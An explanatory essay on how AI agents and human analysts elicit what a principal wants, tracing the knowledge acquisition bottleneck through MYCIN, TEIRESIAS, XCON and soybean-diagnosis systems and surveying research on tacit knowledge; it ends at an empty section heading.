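# Eliciting a Principal's Intent Through AI-Led Questioning, and Why Expert Systems Struggled

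## What it means to find out what someone wants

Eliciting intent means finding out what a person or organisation wants done when their first instruction leaves part of it out. Architects and travel agents do this in their work, and software engineers have a field of study for it called requirements elicitation. AI systems now have to do it too, because people give them whole jobs, such as writing a program or arranging a trip, and leave them to work out the steps.

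Most people could ask a colleague to "book me a train to the conference" and expect a ticket, yet the request leaves nearly all of the booking open. *LHAW* (2026), which studies how AI agents fail when researchers remove parts of their instructions, sorts missing information into goal, constraint, input and context. The train request is missing some of each. The goal is unclear because the traveller may need to be there for the opening session or only for their own talk on the second day, and may or may not want a return ticket. The constraints might include a budget, a latest arrival time, an employer's rule against first class or a need for step-free stations. The missing inputs include the name of the conference, the departure station and the traveller's railcard number. The missing context could be a meeting that same morning. In the failures behind these categories, agents without context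 made systematically wrong assumptions, and agents without a clear description of the expected output produced work that was correct under some reading of the request but fell short of what the user needed.

The traveller here is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, uses the word in much the same way. The *request* is what the principal says at the start. *Intent* means the goals and constraints the principal wants the work to satisfy, stated or not. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, similarly defines it as the condition that a person's desire or intention places on the outcome. A *requirement* is one condition the work must meet to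 count as right. The *specification gap* is the difference between the request and everything the finished work must satisfy. *Elicitation* is drawing out goals, constraints or knowledge from a person, by questions or other means, and a *clarifying question* aims to settle what a request leaves open. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person uses but does not, or cannot, put into words.

People have good reason to keep requests short. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that leaving things unsaid spares people a great deal of tedious explanation, and that it works as long as both sides share the background. An assistant who has worked for someone for ten years can fill in most of the train booking without asking, but a stranger cannot. People seem to think of AI as more like the stranger. Participants in *Compass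 vs Railway Tracks* (2026), which compared how people specify long pieces of work for humans and for AI, expected a human colleague to grasp unstated needs and assumed that an AI would not.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 56% of them, the opening instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself and would have had to get the rest some other way. The sample is small and covers only software, but it gives some idea of how often people leave requirements out of their instructions.

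Most AI systems that take such requests run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it further on conversations so that it writes the assistant's part. It becomes an agent when they connect it to tools and let it act. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the cycle by which an agent uses tools. The model writes a message to a tool, such as a timetable search. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there until it ends its turn. Some tool calls, such as sending an email, deleting a file or buying a non-refundable ticket, are hard or impossible to undo.

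### The elicitation loop

People and programs elicit a principal's intent through the same loop: they notice a gap in what they know, choose a question, interpret the answer, revise their estimate of the intent, check that estimate, and act.

An agent must first notice that a request is incomplete, and it can fail to do so without any outward sign. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research for a user, sorts their responses to a vague query into three classes: asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and answering as though the query were complete. An agent that writes "I have assumed you want to arrive on Monday night" may be wrong, but the traveller can see the mistake and correct it. If the agent doesn't state its assumption, the traveller may not discover the mistake until they reach the station.

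Choosing a question is hard because there are endless possible questions. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. *Asking What Matters* (2026) sets two conditions for a question: it must be relevant to the task, and the principal must be able to answer it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the prompt for the model that writes the questions restricts it to the user's intent and rules out anything the agent's tools can retrieve. Under that rule, an agent with access to a train timetable should not ask the traveller when the trains run.

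The questioner then has to interpret the answer. Drawing on interviews between a software analyst and people playing customers, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, split this into two stages. The analyst first gives the customer's words a meaning, then accepts or rejects that meaning depending on whether it fits what they already understand of the project. If it doesn't fit, the analyst asks another question. If a wrong meaning happens to fit, the analyst accepts it and neither side notices. For example, when the traveller says "I need to be there by nine", the agent may take "there" to mean the city and choose a train that arrives at 8.50. That reading fits all the information the agent has, but the traveller meant the conference hall, half an hour away by bus.

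Liu and colleagues formalize the next step, revising the estimate. A task has a set of true requirements, R = {r₁, r₂, …, rₙ}, each of which the finished work either meets (1) or fails (0). The agent forms an estimate of R from the instruction and updates it with each new observation, such as a reply from the user or a line in a log file. Liu and colleagues score the outcome as the product r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, so a single failure brings it to zero. M R and colleagues use a more lenient measure, in which each detail has a weight and the score is the share of the total weight that the result satisfies. Each measure suits some requirements of a train booking, since a ticket that gets the traveller in after their own talk is worthless, but one with a backward-facing seat is only slightly worse.

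To check its estimate, the agent shows it to the principal before relying on it, for example by asking, "the 17.14 on Monday, one change, £62, no refunds, shall I buy it?" Ram and colleagues observe that in systems that do this, a correct inference can't be told from a wrong one until somebody asks the user. After the check, the agent either repeats the loop or acts. Acting can restart the loop, for instance when the fare has sold out and the traveller must choose between a later train and a more expensive one.

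### Four kinds of gap

Some details that a request leaves open don't matter to the principal, who would accept any reasonable choice. Few travellers, for example, care which carriage they sit in. Ram and colleagues call such details underconstrained, and an agent can fill them in without asking. But an agent can seldom tell from the request alone which details these are. When the choice does matter, the principal may have left the requirement unsaid, be unable to put it into words, not know it, or not have decided it. What a question can achieve depends on which of these is the case.

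An *unsaid* requirement is one that the principal knows and could state. For example, the traveller dislikes changing trains and would say so if asked. Most unsaid requirements are left out innocently, but *Unknown knowns* (2011), a panel paper on software requirements, notes that people also withhold what they know on purpose because they see some advantage in it. A traveller who wants the early train to spend the afternoon with a friend may prefer not to explain this to the employer's booking system. A direct question is enough when the principal has innocently left something out, but it may get a false answer when they are withholding it on purpose.

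An *inarticulable* requirement is one that the principal holds but cannot put into words. Ram and colleagues mention a parent who wants an alert when a toddler is "getting into mischief". The parent knows exactly what counts as mischief but cannot list the criteria. The traveller may also know which connections are too tight at a familiar station but be unable to give a rule. The standard reference for this idea is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Zappavigna (2007) objects that speakers do express such knowledge, through grammatical patterns they are not aware of using, so a trained interviewer could draw it out.

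In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which texts people in seven fields would reward. They compared models that learned directly from the texts and verdicts with models limited to criteria that someone could write down or program. Written and programmed criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but for as little as 61% in a group of fields that includes fiction and peer review. These preferences are the shared tastes of large groups, and the researchers stop short of calling the remainder tacit knowledge. Still, the figures suggest that most of what people want in many kinds of work can be put into words, and that the share that can't be varies widely with the kind of work.

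Requirements *unknown* to the principal follow from facts that the principal is unaware of. In Liu and colleagues' main example, an online checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so a retry module built as instructed would charge customers twice. The owner certainly wants each order charged once but does not know that retrying puts this at risk, and questions about preferences would not reveal what is in the logs. For the traveller, the unknown fact might be a line closure on the day of the conference. The agent has to look for such facts itself, and may then need to tell the principal about them before asking anything. Liu and colleagues complain that many earlier tests of AI agents cannot measure this, because the simulated user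 (a language model that plays the principal) already has every requirement and supplies whatever the agent asks for.

An *undecided* requirement does not exist yet. The traveller has not decided whether to stay for the closing dinner, so there is no right answer for the agent to find. Ram and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as partial, in which a person can commit to an end and fill in the details as they go. Asking about the dinner may prompt the traveller to decide, and how the agent asks may then affect the decision.

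It is easy to confuse someone who hasn't decided what they want with someone who has but can't put it into words, since neither can say what they want and both recognise it when they see it. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an account of building a grading system with AI help, describes a feature that matched its specification exactly but didn't meet the need. The feature first gave a score for each criterion, and after two revisions it gave readable explanations instead. The account calls the requirement tacit and says it became clear only through use, but it could equally be that nobody had decided what the feature should do until there was a version to react to. In principle, a preference that existed beforehand should stay much the same whichever options the person sees first, while one formed on the spot may change.

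Requirements can also be classified in other ways. Sutcliffe and Sawyer, in *Requirements elicitation*, had already sorted software requirements by how well people know them. Ram and colleagues reasonably treat unsaid and inarticulable requirements as one class, because in both cases the user already has an answer in mind. But the difference matters considerably for judging what questions can do, because a plain question will usually settle an unsaid requirement but often won't settle an inarticulable one.

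### Eliciting knowledge and eliciting intent

Eliciting intent means finding out what a principal wants done, while eliciting knowledge means finding out how an expert does a task. The builders of expert systems, programs that solve problems in a narrow field with rules taken from human experts, were eliciting knowledge when they questioned doctors or engineers about their work. An experienced travel clerk can explain which connections tend to fail in winter, but only the traveller can say whether missing the opening session would matter.

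Finding out what someone wants differs from finding out what an expert knows in what would make an answer wrong. Ram and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind, that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to come to match a desire or an intention. A knowledge engineer, who interviews an expert and turns the answers into rules for a program, can therefore test a rule on past cases and find that the expert was mistaken. A record of past journeys could not show that a traveller is wrong about wanting to arrive the night before, though it might show that they are wrong about what they need for that, such as which train to take. Similarly, an expert who gives two incompatible rules has made an error somewhere, but a principal who gives two incompatible wishes may just have changed their mind.

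In practice, a single conversation often has to elicit both intent and knowledge. Ferrari and colleagues write that an analyst listens for two things, system needs and facts about the customer's field. One of their customers, an expert in art history, wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He mentioned that he did this by the "connoisseurship method", which compares a painting's style and themes with those of earlier works. The analyst had never heard of it. The customer's wish for the software was intent, but the analyst could not have understood that wish without knowledge of the method. Both kinds of elicitation depend on what people manage to put into words, and in both, a plausible misreading can go unnoticed.

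### A wrong picture of the goal

Alignment, in AI research, is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people mean them to pursue. OpenAI lists misunderstanding a request under misaligned goals, with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It lists execution errors separately. In these, the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out, such as getting a medication dose wrong. Greater skill should reduce execution errors, but it does much less for an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal. A more skilled assistant that misunderstood the desktop request would delete the files faster and more thoroughly.

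The results of Liu and colleagues support this for software and research tasks. Eight frontier models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks on the first attempt when every requirement was written down. Their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they had only the user's partial instruction, although they could have discovered each missing requirement from the project files or by running experiments. The models could plainly do most of this work, but they lacked an adequate account of its requirements.

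An agent can also read too much into a request. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to look past the literal words to the user's final goal and to background standards the user might not mention even when asked. But they also warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and they count needless clarifying questions on simple tasks as a fault. Elicitation can only help an agent learn what the principal wants. An agent that already knew this and pursued something else would be a different alignment problem, which questioning the principal would not solve.

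## Why expert systems struggled

From the 1960s to the early 1990s, researchers and companies built expert systems by questioning specialists and turning the answers into rules. Some of these programs worked very well, but most of the early commercial ones were out of use by 1992. The usual explanation is that getting knowledge out of experts and into a program was so slow and difficult that it held everything else back, a problem known as the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. The builders kept records of individual questions and the rules they produced, which are detailed enough to check how much of the trouble came from the questioning.

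### From an interview to a rule

Talk of a bottleneck goes back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program that helped chemists identify molecules from mass spectrometer readings. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's book on the Stanford systems, describes how DENDRAL's programmers at first wrote chemical facts into the code. One function, WEIGHT, returned the atomic weights of several common elements, such as 12 for carbon, and a programmer had to rewrite it whenever a test case involved a new element. The team soon moved these facts into separate lists, which were much easier to extend.

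MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics, applied the same separation to medical judgement. Its knowledge took the form of if–then rules, and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, applied them to a patient. In the 1974 version, a user could add a rule by typing it in rough English. MYCIN translated the text into its internal code, translated the code back into English and asked the user to approve the result. This is how it handled RULE200, which helps to identify a bacterium:

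| What the user typed | What MYCIN printed back |
|---|---|
| The organism is a gram negative rod | The stain of the organism is gramneg, and the morphology of the organism is rod |
| It is anaerobic | The aerobicity of the organism is anaerobic |
| It was isolated from the blood | The site of the culture is blood |
| You think the portal was the GI tract | The portal of entry of the organism is GI |
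| It is probably a bacteroides (certainty: 9 out of 10) | There is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) that the organism is bacteroides |

MYCIN split the first line in two because it stored a bacterium's shape separately from its reaction to a laboratory stain. It also dropped the words "you think", which turned a doctor's opinion about where the bacteria had entered the body into a plain condition about the organism. The user approved the rule anyway. Reading a rule back like this can catch a misunderstanding only if the user spots it in the program's own vocabulary.

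The .9 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Several rules might bear on the same conclusion, and MYCIN combined their certainty factors. A new rule could therefore be reasonable in itself and still upset the program's answers, so the builders tested every change in a cycle of six steps:

1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
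2. The knowledge engineer makes the changes.
3. The knowledge engineer reruns one or more old cases to see whether they still come out right.
4. If they don't, the two discuss the problem and return to step 1.
5. If they do, the expert tries the program on new cases until a problem turns up.
6. If a substantial number of new cases turn up no problem, the work stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

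MYCIN's builders saw the slowness of this cycle as a key problem in making an expert system, and they wrote tools to speed it up, including one that reran a library of old cases overnight. They also spent a great deal of time outside the cycle, changing the program itself to accommodate new kinds of knowledge that the experts brought up and talking at length with the specialists about their overall approach to infectious disease. They thought the hardest part came before anyone wrote a rule, when the expert and the engineer had to agree on the concepts the rules would use. The vocabulary experts use with novices is probably too crude for solving difficult cases.

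The builders began with two assumptions that would have made the interviews much simpler, but neither always held. One was that the rules were independent enough for an expert to write a new one without looking at the others. Some experts did better when they could see similar rules, largely because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor in isolation. A doctor may not know whether a sign deserves .6 or .7 but still be able to say that it is stronger evidence than one sign and weaker than another. The other assumption was that experts didn't need to learn how the program used their rules. Sometimes they had to know when a rule would apply, and how it would affect the overall answer, before they could write it properly.

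Some mistakes survived the whole process. When the team added code to count how often each rule succeeded, they found that some had never succeeded, although MYCIN had tried them many times. A few of these covered rare circumstances and were worth keeping. Others had conditions that were too specific, perhaps because somebody had copied them down incorrectly.

### A program that asked the questions

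If the knowledge engineer was slow and expensive, a program might do part of the job. Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS to question an expert directly about a case that MYCIN had got wrong. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session about a patient with bacteria in the blood. MYCIN listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely organisms. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* did not belong on the list and that a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus* were missing.

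TEIRESIAS worked backwards from the wrong answer through its record of every rule MYCIN had used. It first displayed RULE184, which gave weak support (.3) to *Pseudomonas* when the organism had a certain shape, stain and tolerance of oxygen and its category was unknown. It asked whether the rule was correct and whether it should have applied to this patient. The expert said the rule was correct but should not have applied, because the category should have been known. The expert then named the category, Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. TEIRESIAS displayed two existing rules that could have led to that category and marked the condition that had stopped each one. One rule required the patient to have caught the infection in hospital. The expert judged both rules correct and agreed that neither should have applied. A rule therefore had to be missing, so TEIRESIAS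 asked for one that would let it deduce that this organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae.

With TEIRESIAS, the expert saw a mistake, the facts of the case and the reasoning that led to the mistake, and was asked what they knew that would have avoided it. Davis contrasts this with asking the expert, "What should I know about the patient?", which leaves them to survey a whole field. Davis thought the TEIRESIAS approach particularly useful when the expert had never put the rule into words.

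The expert typed a rule with two conditions, and TEIRESIAS misread them as four. The expert had to correct two of these and delete the others. The program had no grammar. It looked up what each word might refer to, assembled possible readings and scored them partly by how well they matched its existing rules on the subject. It gave the expectations drawn from those rules more weight than the text, so it tended, as Davis puts it, to "hear what it expects to hear". The program did help with the corrections. For instance, when the expert accepted a new reading of the first condition, it proposed deleting the second, which had come from a different sense of the same word.

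TEIRESIAS then checked the rule against its summary of similar ones. Most rules about category that mentioned the infection and the site of the culture also mentioned where the organism had entered the body, but this one didn't. TEIRESIAS offered to add that condition, taking the value from the patient's record, and the expert accepted. It also suggested a second conclusion, which the expert turned down. It then asked for the reason behind the new rule, stored the answer and reran the case, and all three errors were gone. With the category known, RULE184 no longer applied, and another rule that had been waiting for the category now produced the two missing organisms. A rule about category had removed *Pseudomonas* without mentioning it, and indirect effects like this explain why MYCIN's experts could not always write rules without knowing about the others.

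The session is weak evidence about doctors. Davis had created the error by deleting a rule from MYCIN, and the program's log lists its expert as Dr. Davis, so the person answering the questions had designed them and knew that exactly one rule was missing. Davis is open about the planted error and says that adding one rule at a time suits the later stages of a project, when most of the knowledge is in place. Early on, whole areas are missing and questions have little to refer to. The program's expectations could also do harm, because if the existing rules were wrong or unrepresentative, its suggestions would push the expert towards adding more rules like them.

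An expert could also ask TEIRESIAS what to teach it, and it would go through its topics starting with the weakest, which in one case was a diagnosis with only two rules. But some topics need only three or four rules and others need more than a hundred, so having few rules on a topic doesn't necessarily mean that any are missing. Davis found no easy way to tell from the stored rules alone what they left out. This was an early form of the difficulty AI agents have in noticing that a request is incomplete.

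The infectious disease specialists who worked with the Stanford team never routinely used the whole of TEIRESIAS. The team still regarded the experiment as a success, and much of the code went into EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN that developers could fill with rules from other fields. A later program, ROGET, was designed to help at the start of a project. It asked an expert about the objects in a new field, the purpose of the system and the evidence available, and it used general knowledge of how earlier systems were organised, such as the difference between laboratory results and a patient's own account. MYCIN's builders called ROGET an important step but far from a solution. They had found it easier to make tools for knowledge engineers than for experts, and they concluded that they had underestimated how much intellectual effort it took to build a good set of rules and how much experts needed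 to know about the whole system.

### Rules from experts and rules from examples

A program can also learn rules from cases that experts have already judged, so the experts don't have to explain their reasoning. *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1999, a reprint of work first published in 1980) compared learned rules with rules encoded from experts for diagnosing soybean diseases, and found that the learned rules did better. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) gives figures for PLANT/ds, the system that contained both sets of rules.

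The researchers described each plant by features a grower could report without a microscope, such as the month, the rainfall and the state of the leaves. They wrote one set of rules in a formal notation, based on plant pathologists' explanations of how they recognised each disease. A program produced the other set by generalising from a few hundred plants and the pathologists' diagnoses of them.

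The pathologists distinguished signs that mattered a great deal from signs that merely added support, and the researchers gave these weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Take a plant with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August, in normal weather. It has all the important signs of powdery mildew and half of the supporting ones, so powdery mildew scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew, which grows on the lower surface, scores 0.79 because the plant meets six of its seven important conditions. PLANT/ds would give powdery mildew as its first choice and downy mildew as an alternative, since the scores are within 0.2 of each other. On 340 test cases, the two sets of rules performed as follows:

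| Result on 340 cases | Rules from experts | Rules learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease was the first choice | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease was the first choice or an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules almost always included the right disease, but in about a quarter of cases they ranked another disease above it or level with it. MYCIN's experts had similar trouble with certainty factors. In both projects, the specialists could say which signs mattered but had more difficulty saying how much each one counted. The notation may have contributed to the ranking errors, because the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 were the researchers' assumption and were the same for every disease.

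Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, also object that the learning program in the original experiment already contained knowledge from experts, so the experiment did not test learning from examples alone. Experts had diagnosed the plants the program learned from, and somebody had to decide which features to record. MYCIN's builders thought that choosing the concepts was the hardest part of an interview, and learning from examples still required that choice.

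The data are also in some doubt. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passes on notes by Marion Edwards, who tried to repeat the analysis with the public copy of the data. That copy differed from the original and contained contradictions, including 144 plants with normal stems that were recorded as having fallen over. Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the experts' rules, even for a simple one. For one leaf disease, the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall and the learned rule required normal or low rainfall, and Edwards could not establish which was right. These problems make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they don't show that the experts' rules were better.

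Ben-David and Mandel ran a test that did not rely on prior expert knowledge. They asked business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers from 0 to 4 based on four qualities, such as teaching method and attitude to students, and then to write rules that would reproduce their grades. Most finished grading in under twenty minutes, but writing the rules took most of them more than an hour, and only 14 of the 39 who did the grading completed the rules to their own satisfaction. For those 14, the researchers trained three kinds of statistical model on 70% of each student's grades and tested them on the rest. The models had average squared errors between 0.32 and 0.55, compared with 1.27 for the students' own rules. Judging by the spread of the grades, always guessing the average grade would have given an error of about 1.

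This experiment is closer to eliciting intent than the soybean experiment, because the students were describing their own standards. They applied those standards fairly consistently but could not write them down well. But the test was difficult. The students were not experienced decision-makers, they wrote about 13 rules each for a problem with 625 possible combinations of qualities, and the researchers took the first draft as final. None of the students could see a wrong prediction and correct the rule behind it, which was the purpose of MYCIN's six-step cycle.

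### What happened to XCON after the interviews

Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer manufacturer, let customers choose from hundreds of components when ordering a machine. Many orders were one of a kind, and some had parts missing. Digital had tried several times to write an ordinary program to check orders and lay out the components, and had failed. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University, who built an expert system called R1, later known as XCON.

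*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes interviews that went remarkably fast. An engineer at Digital had already divided the job into smaller tasks, and he gave McDermott two manuals. After about three months, the program had 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott then gave it harder orders and showed the results to Digital's experts. Whenever they objected, they explained what was wrong and usually mentioned several related points, each of which became a rule. McDermott had guessed that the first version contained half the knowledge it needed, but its 250 rules were only a third of the 750 the program had by September 1979.

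The experts seemed able to supply this knowledge only when a mistake reminded them of it. For two of the smaller tasks, they swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant, but they were wrong, and he had written those parts as fixed procedures that would be harder to extend. Still, the whole program had taken less than one person-year. Six experts examined its output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and nearly all were at a level of detail that human configurers didn't work out.

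When Digital's factories started using the program, they expected it to get at least 90% of orders right, but between May and December 1980 staff filed problem reports on about 40% of them. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, missing rules, orders entered incorrectly, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If each report concerned one problem, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders. McDermott's explanation was that the program had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

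McDermott was surprised when a manager at one factory complained that R1 was less useful because it added necessary parts that were missing from orders. Adding them was one of the main reasons for building the program. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the factory's practice was to assemble what it could and ask the customer, who might want the missing part added or the remaining components shipped as spares. R1 had been adding the technically correct part without asking. McDermott changed the program to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

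Maintaining XCON proved harder than building it. Digital set up a group of 12 people to maintain it, most of whom had no background in AI. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an account by one of the company's AI engineers, reports that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. By 1987, XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so difficult to change that Digital designed a new programming language, RIME, and began to rewrite the system in it.

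Much of this work would have been necessary however well anyone had questioned the experts, because Digital kept introducing components, and no interview could have produced the rules for a disk drive that did not yet exist. XCON also became harder to change because its developers added rules one correction at a time, which produced duplicates and roundabout methods. When McDermott's team rewrote the program in 1980, they cut it from 750 rules to about 500 while adding new abilities.

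### What the bottleneck does and does not explain

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to trace commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Over the next five years, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. Gill concluded that many of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic goals. The main causes of disuse were managerial: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or priorities changed.

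This is strong evidence that the bottleneck was not why finished systems fell out of use, since their builders had already put in enough knowledge to make them work. It is much weaker evidence about systems that nobody finished. A project that collapsed during the interviews would hardly have appeared in a catalogue of commercial applications, and companies may have avoided difficult subjects from the start. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, who surveyed British businesses, found that the expert systems in operation were relatively simple in form and scope. The bottleneck could have prevented more ambitious systems from being built, and Gill's survey would not have shown it.

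Gill's managerial and technical causes also overlap. Losing developers is a serious problem for a company if half the rules need changing every year and new staff take a year to learn how to change them. It might not matter if the program hardly ever changes. XCON needed heavy upkeep and survived because Digital paid for a permanent team. Many of Gill's systems probably needed less upkeep than XCON but had nobody to do it. If so, upkeep and organisational failure are largely one explanation, and it accounts for more of the abandoned systems than slow interviewing does.

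XCON's first year in the factories is good evidence that expert systems were brittle, meaning that they tended to fail on cases their rules didn't cover. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that such programs often owe their success to a narrow focus, which may explain why they disappointed people who expected something broader. XCON survived its brittleness because each failure produced a report, and each valid report led to a correction. Brittleness would have been much more dangerous to a system whose developers had left.

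The industry's financial results are a poor guide to whether expert systems worked. *Expert Systems Strategies*, a trade newsletter, reported in its review of 1989 that companies selling specialised AI computers and programming tools had had several hard years, while makers of conventional computers were doing well from customers who used expert systems. Gill mentions that a market once forecast at $4 billion turned out to be about a tenth of that, which gave investors reason to be disappointed.

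The bottleneck was still real. MYCIN's builders struggled with it for years, and the business students ran into it on a problem with only four variables. McDermott succeeded quickly, but under unusually favourable conditions, with written manuals, fairly unambiguous constraints and an engineer who had already analysed the task. Medicine offered few of these advantages. McDermott thought Digital would probably never have adopted the program if the team had begun with the company's older and more complicated PDP-11 computers.

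The knowledge an expert system needed could grow as people used it, so interviewers could not always extract it all from experts in advance. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a retrospective on the industry, lists among the reasons for the industry's failure the assumption that the necessary rules already existed in experts' heads. In the second half of 1980, R1 gained about 350 rules. Only about 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing, while the other 250 gave it new abilities: configuring incomplete orders in two ways, following special instructions for large customers and planning the layout of a computer room. More thorough interviews with the configuration experts might have produced the 100 sooner, but the other 250 depended on what factories, sales offices and customers wanted from the program, and at least some of that became clear only after people had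 started using it.

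## Knowledge that experts use but cannot put into words

The experts at Digital who wrongly swore they had told McDermott everything had no obvious reason to hold anything back. Interviewers have had the same trouble with helpful experts in many other fields, partly because of how people direct their attention while they work and partly because of how years of practice change a skill.

Michael Polanyi bases his account of tacit knowledge on attention. He argues that people can describe what they attend to directly, but are unsure or unaware of what they rely on while attending to something else. For example, people can recognise a familiar face among a million others without being able to say how. Someone who spots a friend in a crowd attends to the friend while relying on the shape of the nose or the set of the eyes. If they study the nose instead, they can describe it, but they no longer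 notice how it helped them recognise their friend.

Practice can make knowledge harder to put into words. Beginners consciously recall facts and instructions, but with experience the steps blend together and run without conscious attention. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) describes this change as a move from declarative knowledge (knowing facts) to procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). According to Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise*, a practical guide to questioning experts, knowledge engineers sometimes say that the expert has "compiled" the knowledge. Such an expert may attribute a complex decision to a hunch, or say that it was obviously the right thing to do.

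### Mistaken explanations

When an expert says "I don't know how I do that," the interviewer knows that something is missing, but a confident, mistaken explanation is harder to notice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often give such explanations for their own choices. In what looked like a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

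Nisbett and Wilson also retell a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. When asked how they got it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may not have remembered its effect. Before moving the cord, Maier had shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that this hint had helped and the moving cord had not.

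Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly have caused their behaviour. Their answers are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. Nisbett and Wilson admit they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. Picking stockings is also not much like diagnosing a patient, since a doctor may have had to justify diagnoses to colleagues many times. Still, Shadbolt writes that experts commonly give knowledge engineers a valid decision with a spurious reason for it.

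### Skill without answers

*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which people controlled a computer-simulated system and then answered written questions about it. Practice improved their control of the system but not their answers, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when people also talked aloud as they worked, though talking aloud had no effect by itself.

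One of the simulations was a sugar factory. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, explain how it works. The player chooses how many workers to employ and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. With workers counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, both between 1 and 12, the program calculates:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output

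If the last output was 5 and the player employs 8, the next output is 11, which is too high. Employing 7, halfway between 5 and the target of 9, gives 9. On about two-thirds of turns the program also moves the result up or down by one, which makes the rule harder to spot.

Berry and Broadbent found that the better controllers tended to be worse at answering the questions. Some psychologists took this as a sign that conscious and unconscious learning interfere with each other. Buchner and colleagues, including Berry, offer a simpler explanation. For many of the questions, people had to predict what would happen next from an output and a number of workers, which can be combined in 144 ways. Good controllers stay near the target, so they see fewer of these combinations than bad controllers do and are less prepared for the questions. In two experiments, the first with 38 students, Buchner and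 colleagues found the pattern they predicted, but only under some conditions.

This explanation doesn't account for why instruction improved people's answers without improving their control. But it suggests another reason a skilled expert may disappoint an interviewer. Someone who prevents problems in a process may have little experience of the problems the interviewer asks about.

### What surgeons leave out

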